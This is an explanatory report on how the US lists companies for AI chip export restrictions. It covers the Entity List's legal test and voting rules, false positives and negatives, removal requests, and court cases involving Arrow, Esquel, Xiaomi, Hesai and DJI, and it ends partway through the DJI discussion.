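# Error, evasion and due process in listing companies for AI chip restrictions

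## How governments list companies for chip restrictions

Governments that want to keep advanced computer chips from particular users often publish lists of companies, institutes and people who may not receive them without a government licence. The most important is the US Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. Other governments also use lists, sometimes against American firms. In April 2025, China put 16 US entities on its own export control list and barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to them. It later suspended the ban, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a further two-month suspension from 10 November 2026.

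A list of restricted companies can include a company that does not belong on it or leave out one that does. How often either error happens depends a good deal on the rules for adding and removing names. The American rules are public.

### Products, countries, uses and names

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train a large AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and they need more chips to run the finished model for users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it restricts these chips in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It argued that computing power on this scale can support models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and can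 assist cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. But a regulator cannot tell from the chip alone whether a sale is dangerous, because online shops and social media companies run their recommendation systems on the same kind of hardware. BIS saw no comparable threat in those systems and exempted them from one of the new requirements.

A government can attach a licence requirement to a product, a country, a use or a name, and US rules do all four. BIS controls chips above set technical thresholds and requires a licence to send them to certain countries. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a user or use that the licence rules do not allow. A control on use depends on what will happen to the chips after the sale. Under the same rule, a supplier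 needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries, including China. A control on a name applies to one company wherever it does business.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended listing recipients by name in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008), the rule that gave the Entity List its present scope. It argued that requirements by country or by item may be too broad when only particular recipients are the concern, and that naming those recipients spares legitimate trade. Three commenters on the draft agreed in principle. Others warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape the rules altogether. BIS conceded some risk of this but trusted officials to list only those whose conduct merited it.

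For Chinese companies, a listing affects access to the most advanced chips less than might be expected. BIS already requires a licence to supply such chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in Macau or in one of a group of arms-embargoed countries. That group includes China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Entity List mostly broadens the restrictions. An entry can cover every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary servers, and can name a company in Singapore or Taiwan as well as one in Beijing.

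### From proposal to publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened, and the End-User Review Committee now makes the decisions. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency may propose a name. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait.

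The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the legal test in *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A hunch is not enough, but the facts need only support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than proof, and that belief may concern the future alone. When BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it relied on a "significant risk" of chip diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

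The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing, from supporting terrorism to obstructing an end-use check, an inspection to confirm who has the goods and how they use them. Other conduct can also justify a listing. A company need not have broken any US law, and its activities need not have involved American goods. BIS can list a company that obeyed the law of its own country, and in 2008 it refused to add an exemption for such companies. It can also list a company because of a risk outside the company's control, for instance when the company's government persistently prevents US inspectors from doing a check. Only US persons are exempt from listing under this test.

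As early as 2008, a commenter who had worked on licence applications in government wrote that much of the intelligence used as evidence was poor or outdated. The commenter asked for a rule admitting only reports that were less than two years old and certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS declined, saying that the committee could judge reliability case by case and that fixed limits might exclude sound information. That is a fair answer, but it lets the agencies that bring the evidence also assess it, and outsiders cannot check their assessment.

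The four or five voting agencies can add a company to the list by majority vote, but they must agree unanimously to remove or change an entry. Three votes are therefore enough to list a company, and one vote can block its removal. An agency that loses a vote may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. The committee and the board can decide without unanimity, so an agency that opposes a removal can delay it but may be overruled. Only an agency, not the listed company, can start this appeal process.

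The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then publishes the decision as an amendment to its regulations. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), for example, named 11 entities in China and one in Taiwan, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS listed the academy and a Beijing firm for acquiring, and trying to acquire, US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. It also said that they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The explanation is a few sentences long and cites no transaction, date or document. The rule took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. BIS gave no prior notice and invited no comments, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. The only exception was for shipments already on their way to port, which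 had until 24 April to proceed under the old terms.

BIS adds aliases and addresses to each entry because suppliers search by name, but the results can be untidy. The entry for one unit of the Chinese server maker Inspur has eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are number 1036 on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road". These appear to be the same street, because Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and also means "wave". Another company in the same rule is called "Suma Technology" in the explanation and "Suma Techology" in the list itself. In 2008, a commenter asked BIS to include names in their original alphabets. BIS agreed that this would help but said it was unlikely to happen in the foreseeable future because of limited resources.

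BIS can also privately notify an individual exporter that sales to a certain party need a licence, and that party may never appear on any public list. The test is the same as for public listing. The notice may be oral at first if a written one follows within two working days.

### What a listing does to suppliers

Anyone who exports items subject to US export rules, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one needs a licence if a listed party is the purchaser, intermediary, consignee or end user. The party's entry on the list sets the scope of this requirement. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on the list, almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* that the requirement applies even if the exporter does not know of the restriction,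 and a breach can bring civil or criminal penalties.

Licence applications are seldom likely to succeed. Each entry states a review policy, most commonly a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows strong reasons to grant it. BIS applied that policy to the Beijing academy in March 2025. For the Inspur companies, listed in the same rule, it chose a stricter "policy of denial", which as written makes no exception for applicants with strong reasons.

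Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so these requirements would do little to restrict chips if they covered only American-made goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks some entries with "footnote 4", which extends US export rules for those companies to foreign-made items produced from certain US technology or software, or by a plant that is itself a product of such technology. According to a BIS table on foreign-made goods, this applies when the supplier knows either that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction or that the item will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. All 12 of the March 2025 entities carry the footnote. A Taiwanese factory that uses American design software may need US permission to sell to them, even if its products have never been in the United States.

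The restrictions on a listed company also apply to its branches and operating divisions, according to *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last revised in November 2025. They do not apply to a subsidiary, parent or sister company that is a separate legal person, unless it has its own entry. If such a company buys on behalf of the listed one, as an agent, front or shell, it probably breaks the law, but the supplier has to find out whether it is doing so. In 2025 BIS wrote a broader rule, the Affiliates Rule, to cover foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

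BIS's advice to suppliers, by contrast, encourages caution even about companies that are not on the list. If a customer's name nearly matches an entry, or the customer shares an address with a listed company, that is a "red flag", a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before selling. BIS advises suppliers to treat two addresses as the same unless they can confidently rule that out. It sometimes lists an address without a company name, and the restriction then covers every company using that address. Many dealings with listed companies remain lawful, including buying from them, and BIS does not forbid bank transfers as such, but it regards any transaction with them as a red flag. A cautious supplier may well decide that the business is not worth the trouble, in which case the entry restricts more trade in practice than the law requires.

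### Five American lists

The US has several lists rather than a single blacklist, and five of them matter most for chip companies. BIS runs three, the Pentagon runs one, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, has the fifth.

| List | Kept by | Purpose | Effect on chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | To name foreign parties whose activities are, or may become, contrary to US security or foreign policy interests | Suppliers need a licence for the items in the entry, often all items subject to US export rules |
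| Military End-User List | BIS | To name foreign companies and bodies that BIS treats as military users | Suppliers need a licence for specified items |
| Unverified List | BIS | To name parties for which BIS could not complete an end-use check | A red flag that the supplier must resolve; no licence requirement from the listing alone |
| 1260H List | Defense Department | To identify "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States | None from the listing itself; its legal consequences concern Pentagon contracts |
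| SDN List | OFAC | To impose financial sanctions on people and companies | Freezes assets and bars dealings with US persons; under some sanctions programmes BIS adds a licence requirement |

The 1260H List, named after the section of law that requires it, causes the most confusion. It does not itself block chip exports, so a listed company can still buy whatever the export rules otherwise allow. A company removed from it may remain on the Entity List, because different departments decide under different laws. Removal from the Entity List, in turn, lifts only the requirements that the listing imposed, so a Chinese company taken off it still needs a licence to buy the most advanced chips.

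### Errors and due process

A false positive is a party that does not meet the test for listing but is listed anyway, or that suppliers treat as listed, such as a firm whose name resembles a listed one. A false negative is a party that meets the test but escapes restriction, such as an unlisted subsidiary that does the same military work as its listed parent.

Both definitions depend on the legal test, which is loose. A company that has never passed on a chip is correctly listed if the facts gave officials reasonable cause to see a significant risk. A list could therefore be legally accurate and still include many firms that would have done no harm. Evidence that the entries meet the test does not settle whether they identify dangerous users, and vice versa.

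Reducing one kind of error also increases the other. A lower threshold for listing catches more dangerous users but also more harmless ones. The committee's voting rules favor listing too, since a majority can add a company but removing one requires a unanimous vote. This is defensible if missing one diverter does far more damage than a wrongly listed company suffers. But the wrongly listed company then depends heavily on the procedure for correcting mistakes.

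Lawyers call the fairness of such procedures due process. Its basic elements are notice of what the state is doing to a party, reasons specific enough for the party to answer, and a chance for it to make its case to a reviewer who is independent of those who made the decision.

Companies get no notice that they are being added to the Entity List until the listing is published. In 2008, two commenters proposed that BIS warn a company and hear its arguments before listing it. BIS refused, saying that a listed party could petition afterwards and could appeal if the government denied a licence to supply it. A warning could also let a company stock up on chips before the rule took effect, though BIS did not make that argument in its reply. The appeal is limited, because a supplier must first apply for a licence and be refused, and the appeal then reviews only that refusal and leaves the listing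 in place.

BIS now explains its listings somewhat better than it once did. In 2008 it rejected a commenter's request that the list state why each party was on it. The commenter had cited a Japanese government "warning list" as a model. The list still gives only the relevant section of the regulations, but the rules that add names now include short explanations, like the one for the Beijing academy. A company can learn from such an explanation what the government thinks of it, but will find little in it to rebut.

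A listed company can reply by submitting a written request for removal, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours to prepare. The request goes to the End-User Review Committee, which made the listing, and the restrictions stay in force while the committee considers it. The committee must respond in writing with its decision and state that it is final, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for a refusal. The company cannot appeal within the department. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for most suits against federal agencies.

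BIS may remove a company from the list if the company no longer engages in the conduct that led to the listing and is unlikely to do so in future, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. Both conditions assume that the listing was correct when it was made, so a wrongly listed company has to seek removal under a standard written for companies that have changed their conduct. Yet BIS cited the removal request as one of the safeguards in 2008, when a commenter worried about companies being listed over inspections that they had never failed or that nobody had attempted.

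## Arrow Electronics and Esquel: getting off the Entity List

BIS removed the Chinese businesses of Arrow Electronics, a chip distributor based in Colorado, from the Entity List in autumn 2025, about a month after adding them. It had listed a mill belonging to the clothing maker Esquel in July 2020. Esquel petitioned for removal and then sued, but the mill was still listed two years later when an appeals court ruled against the company. Both companies denied BIS's accusations.

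### Arrow's listing and removal

On 8 October 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 26 companies and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates to the Entity List. It listed ten of the Chinese companies over parts found in drones. BIS explained that since 2017 countries in the Gulf and the Middle East had recovered armed drones operated by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis in Yemen, and that the debris contained American electronic components. It said it had information "indicating" that the ten companies had facilitated the purchase of some of these components. It did not say which company had handled which parts, when, or whether the company knew where they were going. Whether the company knew matters a great deal for a distributor, which sells to other businesses and may never learn who ends up with the goods.

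Two of the ten were Arrow China Electronics Trading Co. and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co. BIS gave the first company one alias and more than 20 addresses across China, and the second six aliases and seven addresses in Hong Kong. One of the six aliases was "Arrow Electronics", the name of the American group. BIS cannot list a US person under this test, but any supplier checking customers by name would now find a match for any part of the group. The entries covered all items subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial. The Affiliates Rule was in force at the time, so the restrictions also applied to the two companies' foreign subsidiaries.

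Arrow said that its units fully complied with US rules and that it was discussing the listings with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025). It also said that the Hong Kong company listed under its name was not an Arrow affiliate, but that the six "aliases" were. Within about ten days, BIS had allowed trade with Arrow's businesses to resume, and by 18 October Arrow was telling reporters that those businesses would be removed from the list.

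The formal removal took effect on 10 November, 33 days after the listing. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited information about how the six aliases were related to Arrow China, together with commitments from all these parties to improve their export compliance. BIS concluded that they did not pose a significant risk. It did not say that the listing had been a mistake or withdraw its statement about the drone parts.

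The information about the aliases suggests that BIS had confused separate companies, while the compliance commitments suggest that it reached a settlement with a business that had room to improve. BIS did not say how much weight it gave to either. It therefore has not admitted that Arrow's case was a false positive, although its handling of the Hong Kong entry comes close to an admission. An alias should be another name for the listed company, and BIS removed all six aliases after learning more about which companies the names belonged to.

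The November rule kept Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co. on the list, with the same presumption of denial and the same seven addresses. BIS did not say which addresses belonged to that company and which to its former aliases. If one of the removed businesses operates from a listed address, its suppliers still have a red flag to resolve. The name still on the list also resembles that of every other company in the Arrow group.

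### What a removal request involves

Arrow's removal went through section 744.16 of the export regulations, which governs requests to the End-User Review Committee. A request must be in English and give reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first reviews it internally, and the committee then has 30 calendar days from receiving it to decide, according to BIS guidance. BIS warns that its internal review may add to this period but sets no time limit on that review, so a company cannot tell from the published deadline when it will get an answer.

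Even after the committee votes unanimously for removal, the listing's licence requirements remain until BIS publishes a notice in the Federal Register. Arrow's suppliers could resume trade weeks before BIS published Arrow's notice, so BIS can evidently offer relief sooner when it chooses.

The regulation gives little guidance on what a persuasive request contains. *Can an entity be removed from the BIS Entity List?* (2020), a guide by the law firm Porter Wright, cites a 2013 BIS notice that named cooperation with the US government and assurances of future compliance as favourable factors. The firm suggests that a company set up an export compliance programme and consider offering information about other parties of interest to the government. It also suggests that a company that believes BIS listed it by mistake explain the mistake and supply evidence.

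That advice is sensible but hard to follow when the company does not know what the mistake was. Arrow could produce records of which companies it owned, but a company accused of supporting a military programme would have to show that it gave no such support, without knowing which contract or shipment BIS had in mind. The government does not publish the request, the committee's deliberations or its reply to the company. Outsiders can read about successful requests in the Federal Register but have no comparable record of refusals, so they cannot tell how often requests succeed.

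Some companies stay on the list for years before they are removed. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, a law review article, Moloney (2025) cites Vortex Electronics, FIMCO FZE and Hosoda Taiwan Limited, which each came off about three years after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them, and the Chinese company Hefei Bitland, which came off after four. These periods run from listing to removal, and a company may not have filed a request, or a good one, until late in that time. They are therefore weak evidence for Moloney's claim that the committee far exceeds its 30 days. Hefei Bitland is a particularly weak example, because BIS said that it removed the company following its dissolution.

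### Esquel in court

Esquel is a family-owned textile and clothing group based in Hong Kong. One of its companies, Changji Esquel Textile, operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. The US government has determined that China imprisons Uyghurs and other minorities in the region and subjects them to forced labour. BIS listed Changji and ten other companies on 22 July 2020, saying that Changji was using forced labour by members of Muslim minority groups. Esquel denied this, citing clean audits of its operations. A chip company that sued over its listing would face the same law as Esquel, although Esquel's case did not involve AI chips.

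Esquel sued in July 2021 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have suspended the listing while the case continued. On 31 July, less than four weeks after the suit began, the committee decided to remove Changji "subject to certain conditions". The two sides asked the court to cancel its hearing. But by the end of August, Esquel was asking for a new hearing because the government could not say when it would remove Changji, as the trial judge, Walton (2021), recounted in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. Esquel told the court that the listing had cost it market share and forced it to lay off workers, and that it could not recover the money it was losing.

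The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court examine whether an agency had enough evidence and explained its reasoning, and set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Pagano's *Contrary to National Security* notes that the smartphone maker Xiaomi used the Act in 2021 to win an injunction against the Pentagon, which had put it on an earlier list of Chinese military companies. Esquel could not do the same, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Entity List from that kind of review. Its case showed that Porter Wright had been wrong to tell companies, five days after BIS listed Changji, that they could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if the committee refused to remove them.

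The remaining claim was that BIS had acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers. Courts allow such claims even where Congress has barred the usual legal challenges to an agency, because they assume Congress still wants the limits it placed on the agency enforced. In the leading case, from 1958, the Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the National Labor Relations Board because the board had done something its own statute specifically prohibited.

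The test is very hard to pass. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, listed three things a company must show: the law bars review only by implication, not expressly; the company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed; and the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Ordinary misreadings of a statute and mistakes about the facts do not count. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw by a losing team in American football.

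Esquel argued first that BIS had no power to list a company over human rights. The 2018 Act requires the Commerce Department to keep a list of foreign parties under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear elsewhere in the Act, among the general aims of export controls. Esquel argued that Congress had excluded other grounds for listing by naming these.

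Both courts rejected this argument. Another clause of the Act lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, unless some other law prohibits it. The judges held that this clause was broad enough to cover listings over human rights, and that nothing in the Act forbade them. Esquel's lawyers had also conceded that the department could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers, which made it hard to argue that it couldn't add the same companies to the existing list. The appeals court added that judges owe the executive particular deference in foreign affairs and national security. The court's reading of the Act makes it hard for any company to argue that BIS listed it for the wrong kind of reason, since the Act's aims include carrying out US foreign policy in general.

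Esquel's second argument was that BIS had neither possessed nor offered the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. Judge Walton replied that the regulation does not require BIS to disclose its facts to the listed company. Even if it did, he said, the statement about forced labour might well be enough, since the regulation does not say how detailed a disclosure must be. He regarded the complaint that BIS had ignored Esquel's audits as, in substance, an Administrative Procedure Act claim.

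The appeals court went further and doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations, because the doctrine exists to enforce limits set by Congress. Even if some breaches did count, Katsas wrote, this kind of review gave the court "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". BIS must have specific facts before it lists a company, but under this ruling a company cannot use an ultra vires claim to make a judge check whether those facts exist or are true.

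The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in October 2021, and the appeals court upheld his decision on 19 July 2022. Because the case was at this preliminary stage, the courts decided only that Esquel was unlikely to win, not whether Changji used forced labour. Esquel had also claimed a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of due process, but it did not rely on that claim when it sought the injunction, and the courts did not rule on it.

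The Supreme Court has since ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, in its June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Moloney sees a risk that courts will now define "national security" more narrowly than BIS does, but expects them to uphold its listings in most cases. The decision's effect on listed companies may be limited, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 Act exempts the Entity List from the relevant part of that law. A court that did read the 2018 Act more strictly could limit the permitted grounds for listing, but this would not help a company that BIS had listed on a permitted ground using bad evidence.

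### A disputed listing and an earned removal

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is in roughly that position, if its own account is right. BIS listed it in March 2025 for developing AI models and chips for defence purposes. The academy called this a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It described itself as a private non-profit research institution and publicly urged BIS to remove it.

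*Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the academy defended itself by pointing to the openness of its work. The academy said that it had released about 200 AI models and nearly 100 datasets, that users had downloaded its models more than 600 million times, and that it had taken part in international discussions on AI safety. Much of this can be checked, but it does not refute the accusation. A non-profit institute can publish most of its research and also do defence work, and an army can download an open model like anyone else. The public evidence is too thin to say whether the academy was listed in error.

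A mistaken listing would also do harm beyond the academy's own research. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) argued that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on the risks of AI. That could be true even if BIS was right about the defence work, since an institute can supply the military and still be a useful partner in safety discussions.

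Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, got off the list in 2024 by changing its conduct. BIS had listed it that February for allegedly helping the Egyptian government target human rights activists and dissidents (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2024, *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*). The company was off the list by late October. In the meantime it had acquired new owners and executives, introduced new controls and changed its business model, according to *How a new chapter got Sandvine removed from a US export controls list* (Rubenfeld, 2024). It made these changes in consultation with the Commerce and State departments, which promised to monitor whether it kept its commitments.

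Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, called the removal a "clear example" of how the list can shape corporate behaviour (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In *Proceed with caution* (2024), the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms but worried that BIS had acted before anyone could know whether they would last. Removing a company too early can create a false negative, which BIS could correct only by noticing the relapse and listing the company again.

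Sandvine's removal from the list after eight months suggests that the procedure can work reasonably well when a company knows what it has to change. The same approach is of little use to a company that denies wrongdoing. Esquel could not end a practice that it denied having, and the Beijing academy would still lack details of the alleged defence work even if it had new owners. A wrongly listed company can still offer commitments, as Arrow did, but this may make it look as though it is correcting misconduct.

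### Proposals for reasons and review

Most proposals for reform start with the reasons BIS gives for a listing. Pagano suggests requiring it to disclose more of the "specific and articulable facts" behind each one. Moloney would have the committee explain specifically why a company's activities are a threat, cite the section of the 2018 Act it relies on, and identify the agency whose concerns led to the listing. A company would then know what it had to rebut or change. Moloney's model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. That committee began sending companies letters setting out its grounds after a 2014 appeals court ruling on due process.

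Pagano also recommends wider use of a programme that lets foreign companies receive certain goods without individual licences once they have shown the government that they are reliable. Fewer than a dozen Chinese companies were in it when he wrote. Wider use would help some harmless buyers, but it would not test the evidence behind an existing Entity List entry.

Other proposals concern the committee's workload. A BIS directory listed only three staff members for the committee, although specialists across the member agencies also contribute to its decisions. Moloney recommends more money and staff, a realistic deadline of 60 days for removal requests, and annual reports to Congress and the public. The reports would be especially useful if they gave the number of requests received, granted and refused, which would not reveal anything about a particular company. A longer deadline alone is harder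 to defend. It would better reflect existing delays, but BIS resolved most of Arrow's problem in about ten days.

These remedies would leave the decision with the agencies, and Moloney presents giving better reasons partly as a way for BIS to protect its authority from the courts. Congress would have to restore some of the judicial review that the 2018 Act removed before a judge could examine the evidence as well as the limits of BIS's power. Judges can read secret evidence without publishing it. The trial court in Esquel's case accepted sealed declarations and redacted briefs, though these dealt with other matters.

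The government's case against greater disclosure is that it needs to protect its sources and act quickly. Some listings depend on intelligence, and a detailed explanation could show a smuggling network how American officials discovered it. Moloney accepts that confidentiality protects decisions aimed at foreign adversaries. With advance warning, a company that really was diverting goods could stock up and move its business to another company.

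The argument about speed is strong before a listing and much weaker afterwards. Once the restrictions are in force, BIS can give its reasons and hear a reply without releasing any more goods. The concern about sources lasts longer, but it does not apply equally to every fact. BIS publicly said that it had examined drone debris, and it could perhaps have given Arrow the part numbers, which a distributor could have checked against its sales records. Where even a summary would expose a source, an independent reviewer with access to the secret file could test the evidence on the company's behalf, but the Entity List procedure has no such reviewer.

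## Xiaomi, DJI, Hesai and WuXi AppTec: the Pentagon's list in court

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to the Pentagon's 1260H List, so companies on it can make a judge examine the evidence against them, which Esquel could not do with BIS's evidence. Several Chinese companies have sued under the Act. The list has no direct effect on exports, so their cases do not decide who may buy AI chips, but they have made public the kind of evidence that officials use to connect a company with China's military, and some of it was poor.

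### Xiaomi and Luokung

The Pentagon drew up the list's predecessor under a 1998 law that it had left unused for about two decades. It published the first 20 names in June 2020 and added 15 more by the end of the year. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from buying shares in the listed companies, and two months later he ordered existing shareholders to sell within a year of a company's listing.

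On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, without giving a reason. When Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon produced the two-page memo behind its decision, which relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G mobile networks and AI, which the Pentagon considers essential to modern military operations. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had also honoured its founder, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

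In *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the restrictions on 12 March, three days before they were due to begin. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. If investing in them were enough, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company working on a technology with military uses, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries too. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of companies that made infant formula, chili sauce and barley wine. The memo also misquoted the law in a way that made it broader, and went straight from the investments and the award to the conclusion that Xiaomi qualified.

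Much of the case depended on the word "affiliated". The 1998 law covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry, and the government's lawyers argued that a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics" could amount to affiliation. Contreras held that affiliation requires effective control or common ownership, which is roughly the definition in the Pentagon's own regulations. On the evidence before him, Xiaomi had no such tie. He accepted that judges owe the government extra deference on national security, but he doubted that weighty security interests were at stake. The government's lawyers had conceded that they could not identify any technology Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

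In May 2021 the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list. That month Contreras also granted an injunction to Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, for similar reasons.

### A broader law

By then Congress had already passed a new law, Section 1260H, which dates from early January 2021, two weeks before the Pentagon listed Xiaomi under the old one. Section 1260H covers companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and that the Chinese military owns, controls or uses as agents. It also covers any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces.

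The law defines a contributor by a list of categories, which Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). Some categories cover military business, such as holding a Chinese licence to produce weapons or advertising on a military procurement platform. A company can also qualify through its location or its relations with the state, by having premises in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone", working with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on research, or knowingly accepting government help through science programmes that military industrial planners started. The Secretary of Defense can also add any other entity he considers appropriate.

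In December 2024 Congress widened the law again. It made affiliation with the Chinese military or several other parts of the state enough for listing, and defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". That is close to the meaning Contreras had rejected, so a company in Xiaomi's position would now have a harder case. Congress also added new kinds of contributor, including companies the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion". But it also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each entry. The amendments let the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company.

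Congress has meanwhile made the consequences of a listing more severe. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. A year later the ban will extend to their goods and services bought through Pentagon contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Listed companies also lose access to certain contracts and funds from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy.

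### What makes a company a contributor

Friedman's 2025 ruling on Hesai has the fullest discussion of the contributor test. Hesai is a Nasdaq-listed Shanghai company that makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. Carmakers use them mainly for driver assistance and self-driving. The Pentagon put Hesai on the list in January 2024, alleging that it was affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon asked the court to postpone the hearing, removed the company in October 2024 and immediately listed it again on four grounds instead of one.

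Friedman needed only one ground to uphold Hesai's listing, the location of its development centres. Hesai had built or planned centres in two industrial zones, one in Chongqing and the other in Shanghai's Jiading district. The Pentagon cited a policy document that made promoting "military-civilian integration" a key task for the Chongqing zone, and an article about an industry alliance set up for the same purpose in Jiading. Hesai objected that if an address in such a zone were enough, Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would also count as contributors. Friedman replied that the law covers any entity "residing in" such a zone.

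Friedman did not think this alone made Hesai a Chinese military company, because the law refers to a contributor "to the Chinese defense industrial base". The Pentagon argued that any company in one of the categories automatically contributed to that base. He held that this reading would leave half the phrase without meaning, and that officials must at some point find a meaningful connection to the military. The Pentagon had itself relied on the same requirement to explain why it did not have to list every company in the two zones, including Volvo.

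Hesai wanted the requirement to cover only companies that supply China's government or military for defence purposes. Friedman considered that too narrow and upheld the listing. His separate contribution requirement still matters a great deal for accuracy. Without it, the Pentagon could list a company solely because of where it had opened an office.

The drone maker DJI tested both parts of the definition in an appeal, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided on 14 August 2026. The Pentagon had listed DJI in 2022, refused its petition for removal and listed it again in 2024 and 2025, each time without warning. According to the court's opinion, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), officials relied on DJI's status as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". China's economic planning agency, which has links to the country's military planners,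 had given 1,636 recipients that status. A news article reported that the status brought tax breaks and cash subsidies, and officials concluded that DJI was receiving them.

DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for the benefits. The court upheld the Pentagon's conclusion, because "substantial evidence" requires only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The article stated that such centres enjoy the benefits, not that they could apply for them. Companies would normally use a tax break open to them, and DJI had a long record of seeking other subsidies. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any help through the status, but the judges gave this claim no weight because it was an unsupported statement in a legal brief.

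The court also rejected a comparison with Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said had the same status and made products with military uses. The Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That rule is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but it means outsiders can infer very little from a company's absence from the list, since officials may never have looked at the company.

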